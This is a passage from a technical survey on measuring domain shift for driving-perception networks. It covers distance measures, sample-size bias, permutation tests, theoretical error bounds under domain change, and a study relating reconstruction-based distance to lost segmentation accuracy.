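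The Fréchet formula uses only means and covariances, so it doesn't reflect other differences in the shape of the distributions. Suppose half of a set of night images come from lit streets with a brightness of 0.45 and half from unlit roads with a brightness of 0.15. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.15, as in the example above, so the Fréchet distance between this dataset and the earlier night dataset is zero, even though the KS statistic is 0.34. *FLD+* (2024) gives a similar case, in which the Fréchet distance between a normal distribution and a mixture of four normal distributions is zero. Real embeddings often aren't normally distributed. *M3-Score* (2026), which concerns medical images, notes that the ReLU, a common network component, regularly breaks the assumption of normality because it sets all negative values to zero.

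Wu explains that the Fréchet distance formula gives a lower bound on the true squared W₂ for distributions of any shape. With unlimited data, a large Fréchet distance therefore means that the embeddings differ, but a small one doesn't show that they are similar.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires neither densities nor a normal distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two datasets' averages of any function from a chosen class of smooth functions. In practice the developer chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar two data points are. The Gaussian kernel is

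k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2w²)),

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for points much further apart than the width w. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within each dataset minus twice the average similarity across them. With a width of 0.2, the average similarity is 0.816 between two day images, 0.686 between two night images and 0.399 between a day image and a night image. So MMD² is 0.816 + 0.686 − 2 × 0.399, or about 0.70.

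To estimate it, the developer replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of images, excluding pairs of an image with itself. The estimate is unbiased, so it averages zero for two samples from the same distribution and is sometimes negative. Computation time grows with the square of the number of images, and two sets of 40,000 make about 3.2 billion pairs. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster approximation.

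The kernel width has a large effect on MMD². Reducing the width from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers MMD² for day and night from 0.70 to 0.18, because even two day images rarely count as similar. With a width of 2, it falls to 0.02, because even a day image and a night image count as similar. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between pairs of points, and *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) uses this rule. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) instead combines several kernels. The median rule is reasonable for a single comparison, but if the developer recalculates the median for each pair of datasets, each distance is measured with a different width. To rank several target domains by distance, the developer should fix the width first.

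The estimate is more sensitive to the kernel width in high dimensions. In an embedding of a thousand numbers, most pairs of images are about equally far apart. If that typical distance is 40 and the width is 10, nearly all similarities are close to e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, and provide little information about how the datasets differ.

MMD also depends on the type of kernel. With a degree-2 polynomial kernel, MMD is zero whenever the means and covariances match, so, like the Fréchet distance, it misses any other differences. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Gretton and colleagues show this with a normal and a Laplace distribution of equal mean and variance. They also plot the function that attains the largest difference, which indicates where the two distributions differ. For driving data, a developer could use that function to find the target images least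 like the training set.

### Proxy A-distance

The last measure replaces the formula with a classifier. The developer marks every image with the dataset it came from, trains a classifier to tell the two apart on equal numbers of each, and measures its error e on images kept out of training. The proxy A-distance is

2(1 − 2e).

A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives a distance of 2. In the brightness example, the best possible classifier labels every image with a brightness below 0.46 as night. It mislabels 14% of night images and 8% of day images, an average error of 11.2%, so the distance is 1.55. The measure approximates a quantity that appears in theoretical bounds on a network's error in a new domain.

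The distance depends on the classifier used to tell the two datasets apart. A simple classifier may miss a real difference, while a powerful one can separate nuScenes from Waymo by traces of image compression alone. Between datasets from different cameras, the classifier's error e is probably often near zero and the distance near 2, whether or not the difference matters for driving. The classifier can also learn to recognise individual drives, so it should be tested on images from drives it wasn't trained on.

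### Why the numbers can't be compared

In a second example, the two datasets come from two cameras in the same evenly lit tunnel. One camera records an average brightness of 0.30 and the other 0.35, each with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

| Measure | Day and night | Two tunnel cameras | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, first to second | 2.13 | 12.5 | 0 to infinity |
| KL, second to first | 4.72 | 12.5 | 0 to infinity |
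| JS | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0 to 0.69 |
| KS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| Wasserstein, W₁ | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 up, in units of brightness |
| Squared Fréchet | 0.0925 | 0.0025 | 0 up, in brightness squared |
| Squared MMD, width 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0 to 2 |
| Proxy A-distance | 1.55 | 1.98 | 0 to 2 |

The measures have different units and ranges, so a squared Fréchet distance of 0.0925 can't be compared directly with a KL divergence of 2.13. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 raises the squared Fréchet distance between day and night from 0.0925 to about 6,015 but leaves the KL divergence unchanged.

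The measures cannot be converted into one another, because they disagree even about which pair of datasets is further apart. KL, JS, KS and the proxy A-distance depend on how much the distributions overlap, and those of the two tunnel cameras hardly do. Wasserstein and Fréchet distance depend on how far the data have moved, which in the tunnel is only 0.05. MMD with a kernel width of 0.2 agrees with them here, but with a much narrower kernel it would behave more like the overlap measures. For a perception network, the Wasserstein and Fréchet ranking is probably more useful in this case, because a uniform brightness change of 0.05 should affect few detectors, whereas night causes problems for most of them.

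Values of one measure aren't comparable across embeddings, so there is no general threshold above which two datasets are "far apart". In *AI's Blind Spots*, Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026) used DINOv2 embeddings to calculate squared Fréchet distances between sets of computer-generated street views of American places, and got values from about 330 to 3,800. With other embeddings, the same formula routinely gives values below 10.

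### From Inception to CLIP and DINOv2

The best-known domain distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017 to score image generators. It applies the Fréchet formula to embeddings from Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Critics have long doubted that such a network is suitable for other kinds of images. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) suggested CLIP embeddings instead, because CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images covering a wide range of subjects.

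The most thorough test is in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023). They paid over 1,000 participants to judge whether images were real or generated, and collected 207,000 judgements covering 41 generators. Then they checked whether generators that fooled more people also had lower distances to real images. With Inception embeddings, the correlation was strong only on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny, simple pictures. Diffusion models made the most convincing images on most of the datasets, yet FID often ranked an older type of generator above them. Replacing Inception with a large version of DINOv2 mostly removed this disagreement.

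Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image influence the Fréchet distance. With Inception, on a dataset of faces, these parts were typically outside the face. CLIP embeddings depended mostly on a few main objects, and DINOv2 embeddings on the whole layout as well as the objects.

Within any one embedding, the Fréchet distance and an MMD-type kernel distance ranked the generators in nearly the same order. For ranking generators, then, the choice of embedding mattered much more than the choice of formula. This result comes from generators trained to imitate one dataset, and it may not hold for two driving datasets that differ in place, weather and camera at once.

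Researchers have been moving away from Inception features. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) switched its experiments from Inception to DINOv2 on Stein and colleagues' advice. A newer metric, CMMD, combines CLIP embeddings with a Gaussian-kernel MMD, which, unlike FID, does not assume that the embeddings are normally distributed. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (November 2026) used DINOv2 for most of its measures but still reported FID with Inception, because that remains the standard figure in the literature.

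The evidence is mixed. In one comparison in *Anomaly Score* (2023), the Inception version of FID tracked human judgements better than the DINOv2 version, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.54 respectively. A more negative correlation is better here because a lower distance should go with more fooled participants. The paper acknowledges that Inception does badly on generators trained on ImageNet.

For driving, agreement with human judges of realism is only indirect evidence that a distance measure is useful. People hardly notice mild noise or compression, but either can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. An embedding that discards fine texture might therefore work well for scoring image generators but miss a change that matters for driving. *M3-Score* raises a related objection to using CLIP on medical images, that a network trained on ordinary photographs has not learned to represent fine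 anatomical detail. This problem is probably smaller for vehicle cameras, because street scenes are ordinary photographs. Lidar data can't be used with these networks at all, because they accept only images.

Image preparation can also distort the result. Wu lists image resizing and JPEG compression among the details that change FID, sometimes so much that degraded images get a better score. Small objects are affected most. Beneduce and colleagues shrink each image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and keep the central 224-pixel square. Applied to a 1600 by 900 nuScenes image, this would remove more than half of the scene, including the pavements at the edges, and reduce a pedestrian 30 pixels tall to 9 pixels. DINOv2 processes images in patches 14 pixels wide, so the pedestrian would be smaller than one patch. The resulting distance would mostly describe roads, buildings and sky. If the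 concern is pedestrians, it makes more sense to crop the detected pedestrians and compare their embeddings.

### Bias from small samples

Two random samples from one distribution never have exactly the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is above zero. The effect is large in embeddings because the covariance matrix has so many entries. An Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

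Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that for normally distributed data the worst-case bias of the usual estimate grows as d²/n, where d is the length of the embedding and n is the number of images. Doubling the embedding length therefore requires about four times as many images to keep this bias the same. In one of their simulations, with d = 5,000 and n = 100,000, the true squared distance was 5, but the estimate averaged 37.9. Its standard deviation across repeated trials was only 0.014, so a small spread between estimates does not show that they are accurate.

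The bias from estimating distances with finite samples can reverse their ranking. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructed two distributions whose true squared distances from a third were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8. With 50,000 samples, the estimates were about 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and their order was wrong in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the order was right every time. The bias depends on the distribution as well as the sample size, so using the same number of images for every dataset doesn't cancel it.

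One remedy uses the fact that the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size. Suppose the true distance is 10, and a developer estimates 16 from one set of 5,000 images and 13 from a separate set of 10,000. Doubling the sample halves the bias from 6 to 3, so 2 × 13 − 16 gives the true distance of 10. Chen and colleagues extend this idea and add a second method, which subtracts the bias term by term. They measured the average error on generated ImageNet pictures with Inception embeddings, using estimates from 300,000 images as the reference.

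| Images | Usual estimate | Improved extrapolation | Term-by-term correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The second method performs best with 50,000 images but is useless with 10,000. Both analyses assume that the images are independent and that one of the two distributions is known exactly. When a developer has only a sample from each domain, both samples add bias.

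Many practical comparisons use far fewer images. Beneduce and colleagues used 150 per place and represented each image as an embedding of 384 numbers. A covariance matrix estimated from 150 images has nonzero variance in at most 149 directions, so it shows no variance in at least 235 of the 384. Their map of which places look alike is plausible, with desert states grouped together, but the individual distances could be quite inaccurate.

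An easy safeguard is to calculate the distance between two random samples from the same dataset and use it as a baseline. Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) did this in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* for photographs of birds, with embeddings from a standard classifier. Random training and test sets were 4.87 apart, and the usual split, which puts different species in each set, was 52.62 apart. For photographs of cars, the figures were 2.33 and 8.59. In both cases, the distance between sets with different classes is clearly larger than sampling noise. Without the baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether 8.59 was large. The baseline works only if the random samples are as large as the sets in the real comparison.

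Unbiased MMD estimates still vary from sample to sample, but they don't have this problem, which is one reason researchers often prefer them for small datasets.

### Permutation tests and video frames

A two-sample test asks whether a measured distance is larger than chance would produce if both datasets came from the same distribution. The critical value depends on the sample sizes, as *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes, so there is no fixed MMD above which a difference counts as real. A permutation test finds the critical value from the data:

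1. Calculate the distance between the two datasets.
2. Pool all the images, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance again.
3. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
4. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 distances, including the original, that are at least as large as the original.

If the original distance is larger than all 999 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.001. This permutation test works with any of the measures. Sample-size bias does not invalidate it, because the bias affects the original and shuffled distances alike. At a 5% level, the test raises a false alarm in at most 5% of cases where the distributions are the same.

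That guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that if the two groups do not differ, swapping any two images between them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) states this condition. Video frames violate it because frames from one drive share the weather, the light, the street and often the car in front. Suppose a developer records two sets of drives in the same district under the same conditions, and in one drive the car is behind a lorry for ten minutes. Thousands of lorry frames then fall in one dataset, and shuffling spreads them over both groups. The original distance therefore exceeds every shuffled one, and the test reports a significant difference between two samples of the same domain.

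The effective number of images shows how serious this is. For groups of m frames with a correlation of ρ between frames in a group, n frames carry about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. nuScenes has 40 labelled frames per scene. If ρ were 0.9, its 40,000 frames would be worth about 1,100 independent images. The bias corrections run into the same trouble, because adding more frames from the same drives makes n larger without adding much information.

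The remedy is to shuffle whole drives, but there may be few of them. With three drives in each dataset, there are only 20 ways to assign the six drives to two groups of three. Swapping the groups leaves the distance unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. A result at the 5% level needs at least four drives in each dataset. A test of whether cities differ in general should shuffle whole cities.

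### Significant but harmless differences

With enough data, a statistical test will detect any difference, however small. Suppose average brightness is 0.600 in one dataset and 0.602 in another, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100,000 independent images. The difference is 4.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Yet the squared Fréchet distance is only 0.000004, and no detector would perform measurably worse. A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data, so a developer who wants to know the size needs to look at the distance itself.

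Even a large distance can be harmless if it comes from something the network doesn't use. If the car's own bonnet is visible in every target image but no training image, a classifier can separate the datasets perfectly and the proxy A-distance is 2. Similarly, any reasonable test would distinguish Lyft's dense lidar scans from those of nuScenes, yet in Wang and colleagues' bird's-eye-view comparison, a detector trained on nuScenes scored only 1.2 points lower on Lyft than one trained on Lyft.

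A network can also fail on a new domain when a test finds no significant difference from the training data. Suppose one target image in 1,000 shows a type of vehicle that is missing from the training data. If those images lie a distance D from the rest, they move the mean embedding by only D/1,000 and add only D²/1,000,000 to the mean term of the squared Fréchet distance. A test on a few thousand images would probably not detect the difference, and the network might miss every one of those vehicles. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a new domain is safe, especially when the sample is small.

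An equivalence test deals with part of this problem by assuming that the distance between the datasets is larger than a margin the developer chose in advance. The datasets pass only if there is strong evidence that the distance is smaller, so a small sample leads to failure instead of false reassurance. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) applies this approach to kernel measures such as MMD. However, choosing a sensible margin requires knowing how much accuracy the network loses at a given distance.

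## What theory guarantees when the domain changes

Learning theory sets upper limits on a network's error in a new domain, based on its error in the training domain and a distance between the two domains. But for deep networks and driving data, most of these limits exceed 100%. All of them also depend on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm.

### The Ben-David bound

The best-known limit is a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers with two possible outputs, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". For every classifier h in a chosen class H, such as all linear classifiers on a given embedding,

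ε_target(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d + λ.

- ε_train(h) and ε_target(h) are the shares of inputs that h gets wrong in the training and target domains.
- d, the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the inputs differ. For any two classifiers in H, compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. d is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. Estimating it takes no labels.
- λ, the joint error, is the lowest sum of training and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

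To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong in the target domain, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than in the training domain. In the training domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. h's target error is therefore at most its training error, plus ½ d, plus the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

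### Why the bound is usually uninformative

Suppose a network has 5% error in the training domain, and a second classifier can tell training images from target images with 2% error. The proxy A-distance is then 1.92. Using it as d adds half of it, 96 percentage points, to the training error. The limit on target error is then 101% plus λ, which every classifier meets because error cannot exceed 100%.

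To guarantee a target error below 15% with a λ of 2%, the second classifier would have to be wrong at least 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. Datasets from two different cameras will rarely be that hard to tell apart.

The proxy A-distance also only approximates d, and it can underestimate d, making the domains look closer than they are. Suppose H contains single thresholds on brightness, the training images are all of medium brightness, and the target images are half darker and half brighter. The best single threshold separates the datasets with 25% error, for a proxy A-distance of 1. But d is 2, because two thresholds on either side of the medium images disagree on exactly those images. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the trained classifier gives only a lower bound on d, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound, which is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers.

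Estimating d from samples adds another term to the limit. For n unlabelled images from each domain, a class of complexity v (its VC dimension) and a failure probability of δ, the term is

4 × √((2v ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n).

A linear classifier on embeddings of 384 numbers has v = 385. With 40,000 independent images per domain and δ = 0.05, the term is about 1.9, even if the domains are identical. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 22 million images per domain. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues had far too little data to get meaningful numbers from the theory, and used it only to predict the shape of the error curves.

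Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh later extended the theory to other measures of error in *Domain Adaptation* (2009), and *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) covers more than two classes. But a limit on average error doesn't directly limit mIoU or mAP, because neither is an average of per-image errors.

### Same inputs, different answers

The bound needs λ, even though nobody can calculate it without target labels. Suppose two countries use an identical road sign that means "give way" in one and "you have priority" in the other. If the images match exactly, every domain distance is zero. A classifier that is always right in the first country is always wrong in the second, and any other classifier's two errors also sum to 100%. So λ is 1, and without it the bound would wrongly imply that a classifier with no errors in the first country also makes none in the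 second.

No method that uses only inputs can rule this out. Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Certifying Whether to Adapt* with two target domains that have the same inputs as the training domain. One keeps the training labels and the other reverses them all. Because the two domains differ only in their labels, unlabelled samples from them are indistinguishable.

For road scenes, λ is probably often small, because "pedestrian" means the same thing in any city and people can label images from both domains. But λ also depends on H. If H contains only linear classifiers on an embedding that discards information about small objects, no classifier in H can detect distant pedestrians in either domain, so λ is large.

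### Different inputs, same accuracy

A large distance doesn't imply a large loss either. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 above −0.5 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The inputs don't overlap, yet a rule that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere makes no errors in either domain.

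Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every target input gives both sets the same distribution between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is zero. But this change also makes the correct answers for the two sets exactly opposite, so λ rises from 0 to 1 and no single classifier can be accurate on both.

This matters because a common technique, domain-adversarial training, pushes a network to give both domains similar embeddings. Suppose half of the training images contain a pedestrian, but only a tenth of the target images do. If the embeddings have identical distributions, the network reports pedestrians equally often in both domains, so its error rates in the two domains must sum to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower limit, which is weaker here (about 7%) but also covers partly aligned embeddings. In their experiments on handwritten and street-number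 digits, target accuracy rose at first during this training and then declined, while training accuracy kept rising. A small distance between the domains' embeddings is therefore poor evidence of target accuracy when the network was trained to align them.

### Importance weighting

Under pure covariate shift, where the correct answers don't change, a developer can estimate target error from labelled training-domain data by giving more weight to inputs that are common in the target domain:

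ε_target(h) = the training-domain average of w(x) × (error of h on x), where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x).

Weighting each training image by p_target/p_train turns an average over the training domain into an average over the target domain. In the KL example, the training domain has 90% dry, 8% rainy and 2% snowy images, and the target domain has 60%, 20% and 20%, so the weights are 0.67, 2.5 and 10. If a network's error on held-out images is 4% in dry weather, 10% in rain and 30% in snow, its average error is 5.0% in the training domain and 10.4% in the target domain. The target figure assumes that snowy images look alike in both domains, but images with the same weather tag can still differ.

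Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives a cruder limit that needs only the smallest ratio C of training to target density:

ε_target(h) ≤ ε_train(h) / C.

Here C is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, so the target error is at most 50%. This bound is far above the true error of 10.4%, but it is still informative.

Both formulas fail if the training domain contains no snow, because the weight for snow is then infinite and C is zero. Dry and rainy images still account for 4.4 points of target error, but the snowy fifth of the target domain could add anything from 0 to 20 points. Software that rescales the remaining weights to sum to one would report 5.5%, which is correct only if the error rate on snow equals the average for dry and rainy images. Importance weighting works only if every input that can occur in the target domain can also occur in the training domain.

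Even when the labelled data includes some snow, the estimate depends heavily on a few images. With these weights, 10,000 labelled images are only about as informative as 3,400 equally weighted ones, and the snow estimate comes from about 200. Using embeddings makes this worse because the developer also has to estimate w(x). If a classifier can separate the datasets almost perfectly, nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few are very large. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses a method that combines estimated weights with a preliminary prediction model, but it still relies on a finite density ratio.

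Developers can also use the weights to retrain a network, but this can increase its error if labels have changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) construct such a case in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In a version with illustrative numbers, training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie above 0.95. The classifier must output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.85, so the classifier outputs 0 for every target input. Weighted training counts only the examples above 0.95, so the classifier outputs 1 for every target input instead. Weighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the correct target answer is 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if the correct answer is 0. The training data and the unlabelled target inputs are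 the same in both cases.

### The Wasserstein version

Researchers have also proved bounds with other distances in place of d. The Wasserstein version applies to classifiers that output a score from 0 to 1, with error as the average gap between the score and the correct answer:

ε_target(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + 2K W₁ + λ.

The condition is that every classifier in H is K-Lipschitz, meaning that its score changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. The gap between two classifiers' scores on the same input then changes by at most 2K per unit. The training inputs can be moved onto the target inputs by an average distance of W₁, so the average gap changes by at most 2K W₁.

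The Wasserstein bound can be informative where the Ben-David bound isn't. The two tunnel cameras in the earlier example had a proxy A-distance of 1.98, which adds 0.99 to the Ben-David bound. Their W₁ was only 0.05, which adds 0.10 to the Wasserstein bound when K = 1. However, a score that has to rise from 0 to 1 between a brightness of 0.4 and 0.5 needs a K of at least 10, which makes the Wasserstein term at least 1.0. Requiring a smaller K rules out that classifier and may raise λ.

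K is hard to control in deep networks. If each of 50 layers could double the distance between two inputs, the guaranteed upper bound on K would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The true value is usually much lower, but it is rarely small, because tiny changes to an image can flip a network's output.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also uses Lipschitz constants, and its bound includes a term for changed labels that developers can estimate even when the inputs don't overlap. But the estimate requires labelled data from the target domain, which developers could use to measure the error directly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) compares its bound with that of Zhao and colleagues and finds its own tighter as the shift grows. The comparison uses synthetic data and logistic regression because the older bound requires knowing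 the correct answers outside the observed data.

### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that an algorithm that sees only labelled training data and unlabelled target data needs both a small d and a small λ to guarantee a low target error. If either condition is missing, then for any such algorithm there are domains where its target error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. This holds even if covariate shift is assumed.

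Their simplest example puts training inputs, all labeled 0, at odd positions on a line and target inputs, all labeled 1, at even positions. Any interval contains nearly the same share of both sets, so d is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains, so no input has two different labels. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the training data is wrong on every target input. Camera images resemble this case in that two recordings almost never contain exactly the same pixels. For such images, assuming covariate shift is useful only alongside another assumption, such as that similar images have similar labels.

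Sample size can be an obstacle even when the domains overlap well. Ben-David's 2012 slides include a worst-case result that assumes that the training density is at least half the target density everywhere and that a known, very simple class contains a perfect target classifier. Under these assumptions, an algorithm for black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels would still need about 3.8 billion examples, labelled and unlabelled together, to guarantee at most 5% error with 95% confidence. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that most of these examples can be unlabelled.

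These are worst cases, and real streets are not adversarial. The theorems show that a guarantee needs some further assumption, not that a detector will fail in a new city. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes another option, "testable learning", in which an algorithm must either output an accurate classifier or reject the target sample.

### Bounds tight enough for deep networks

The Ben-David bound covers every classifier in H, although a developer usually cares about just one network. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) exploit this in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Their method, Dis², trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network on training-domain data and disagree with it on target data. The critic is linear and works on the network's own features or output scores. If Δ is the critic's disagreement rate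 on held-out target data minus its rate on held-out training-domain data, then

ε_target ≤ ε_train + Δ + a sampling term.

Suppose the network has 5% error on training-domain images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those images and 22% of target images. With 10,000 held-out images from each domain and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 3.4 points, so target error is at most 5 + (22 − 2) + 3.4 = 28.4%.

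The guarantee assumes that the critic's Δ is at least as large as the one the true labels would give. This is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with the network, while the true labels aren't chosen to make the network fail. But this excludes the reversed road sign, and checking the assumption for a particular target domain requires labels.

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tightened the bound by no longer training the critic to disagree on target images that resemble training images. They tested both methods on networks that classify whole images, with bounds intended to hold with 99% confidence. The table shows results for critics that use the networks' output scores.

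| Network training | Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and other non-adversarial | Dis² | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| Ordinary and other non-adversarial | ODD | 11.9 points | 93.4% |
| Domain-adversarial | Dis² | 8.8 points | 75.0% |
| Domain-adversarial | ODD | 7.4 points | 73.3% |

ODD is tighter but falls short of its 99% guarantee. Both methods do worse after domain-adversarial training, which hides the differences that the critic needs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimising the loss functions used to train critics need not produce the critic that disagrees most, and a weak critic makes the bound too optimistic. None of the benchmarks involves finding objects or labelling pixels in road scenes, and extending the method to detectors would require a definition of disagreement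 between two sets of boxes.

A more demanding goal is to certify that updating a network on unlabelled target data won't make it worse. Ariq and colleagues try to do this using MMD plus an allowance for changed labels. Their method accepted a helpful update in all 1,000 runs of a problem with only two possible inputs. For image networks on corrupted photographs, one error term alone averaged 45.9 percentage points, and the method rejected every update. Ariq and colleagues don't regard those image results as valid certificates, and they describe informative certification of unrestricted networks as an open problem.

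### What a domain distance can certify

A domain distance alone can't guarantee any level of accuracy. A small distance limits the added error only if it bounds the divergence in the theorem and the developer has separate grounds for believing that λ is small. A Fréchet distance between DINOv2 embeddings, for example, doesn't by itself bound that divergence or show that λ is small. A large distance doesn't prove that the network will fail either, because these theorems give only an upper bound on error.

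Labelled target data avoids the problem. With 500 independent labelled images from the target domain, there is 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5.5 percentage points above the measured one, whatever the shift. Labelling every pixel in those images would take 1,650 hours at ACDC's rate of 3.3 hours per image, but checking only whether the network missed a pedestrian would be much quicker.

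## Studies testing whether distance predicts lost accuracy

A domain distance doesn't guarantee anything about accuracy, but it could still predict it well. To test this, researchers can measure the distance from a network's training data to several labelled datasets and check whether the network loses more accuracy on the more distant ones. Tests on driving data tend to use only three or four datasets and one or two networks, and some papers that propose a distance never compare it with accuracy.

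### Distance from reconstruction errors

In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) wanted to monitor a pixel-labelling network without labels. They trained an autoencoder on the same images as the network. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers, then tries to rebuild the original from them. It needs no labels because the correct output is the input image. They expected it to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

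They scored each rebuilt image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. The autoencoder trained on Cityscapes averaged 29.55 dB on its training images, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8.5 brightness steps per pixel. On KITTI it averaged 20.13 dB, or about 25 steps.

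Löhdefink and colleagues trained one labelling network and one autoencoder on Cityscapes, and another pair on BDD100K. They tested both pairs on the training and validation images of the two datasets and on 200 KITTI images. They measured domain distance as the earth mover's distance between two histograms of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), one for the training images and one for the target images.

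| Trained on | Tested on | Distance (dB) | mIoU | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, training | 0 | 81.2 | 0 |
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, validation | 1.31 | 66.7 | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K, validation | 8.29 | 26.7 | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD100K, training | 8.53 | 23.1 | 58.1 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 | 51.1 | 30.1 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K, training | 0 | 53.8 | 0 |
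| BDD100K | BDD100K, validation | 0.51 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes, training | 0.68 | 45.5 | 8.3 |
| BDD100K | Cityscapes, validation | 0.74 | 43.9 | 9.9 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 3.77 | 44.1 | 9.7 |

The distance is larger in the direction where the network loses more accuracy. The Cityscapes network lost more than 50 points on BDD100K, and the distance in that direction was more than 8 dB. The BDD100K network lost fewer than 10 points on Cityscapes, with a distance of less than 1 dB. The distances probably differ because BDD100K contains more varied images. A symmetric measure such as MMD gives the same value in both directions, so it would not show this difference.

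KITTI does not fit the expected link between distance and lost accuracy. It is the most distant dataset from both training sets, but the network trained on Cityscapes lost far less accuracy on KITTI than on BDD100K.

### Recalculating the correlations

Löhdefink and colleagues summarise these results with Kendall's rank correlation. A pair of datasets is in the right order if the network loses more accuracy on the more distant one. The correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. They report 0.6 for the Cityscapes networks and 0.8 for the BDD100K networks, and describe the distance as strongly rank-correlated with lost accuracy within certain limits.

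Each correlation uses five datasets, including the training set. The training set's distance and accuracy loss are both zero by definition, so its comparisons with the other four datasets are automatically right. Of the six remaining comparisons, distance gets four right for the Cityscapes networks, a correlation of 0.33, and five right for the BDD100K networks, a correlation of 0.67. A random ranking of the four datasets would do at least as well 38% of the time for the Cityscapes networks and 17% of the time for the BDD100K networks.

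Even these figures include the validation images from the network's own domain, so they cover only two unfamiliar datasets for each network. For the Cityscapes network, the distance puts BDD100K and KITTI in the wrong order. For the BDD100K network, the losses on Cityscapes (8.3 and 9.9 points) and KITTI (9.7) are too close for the order to mean much.

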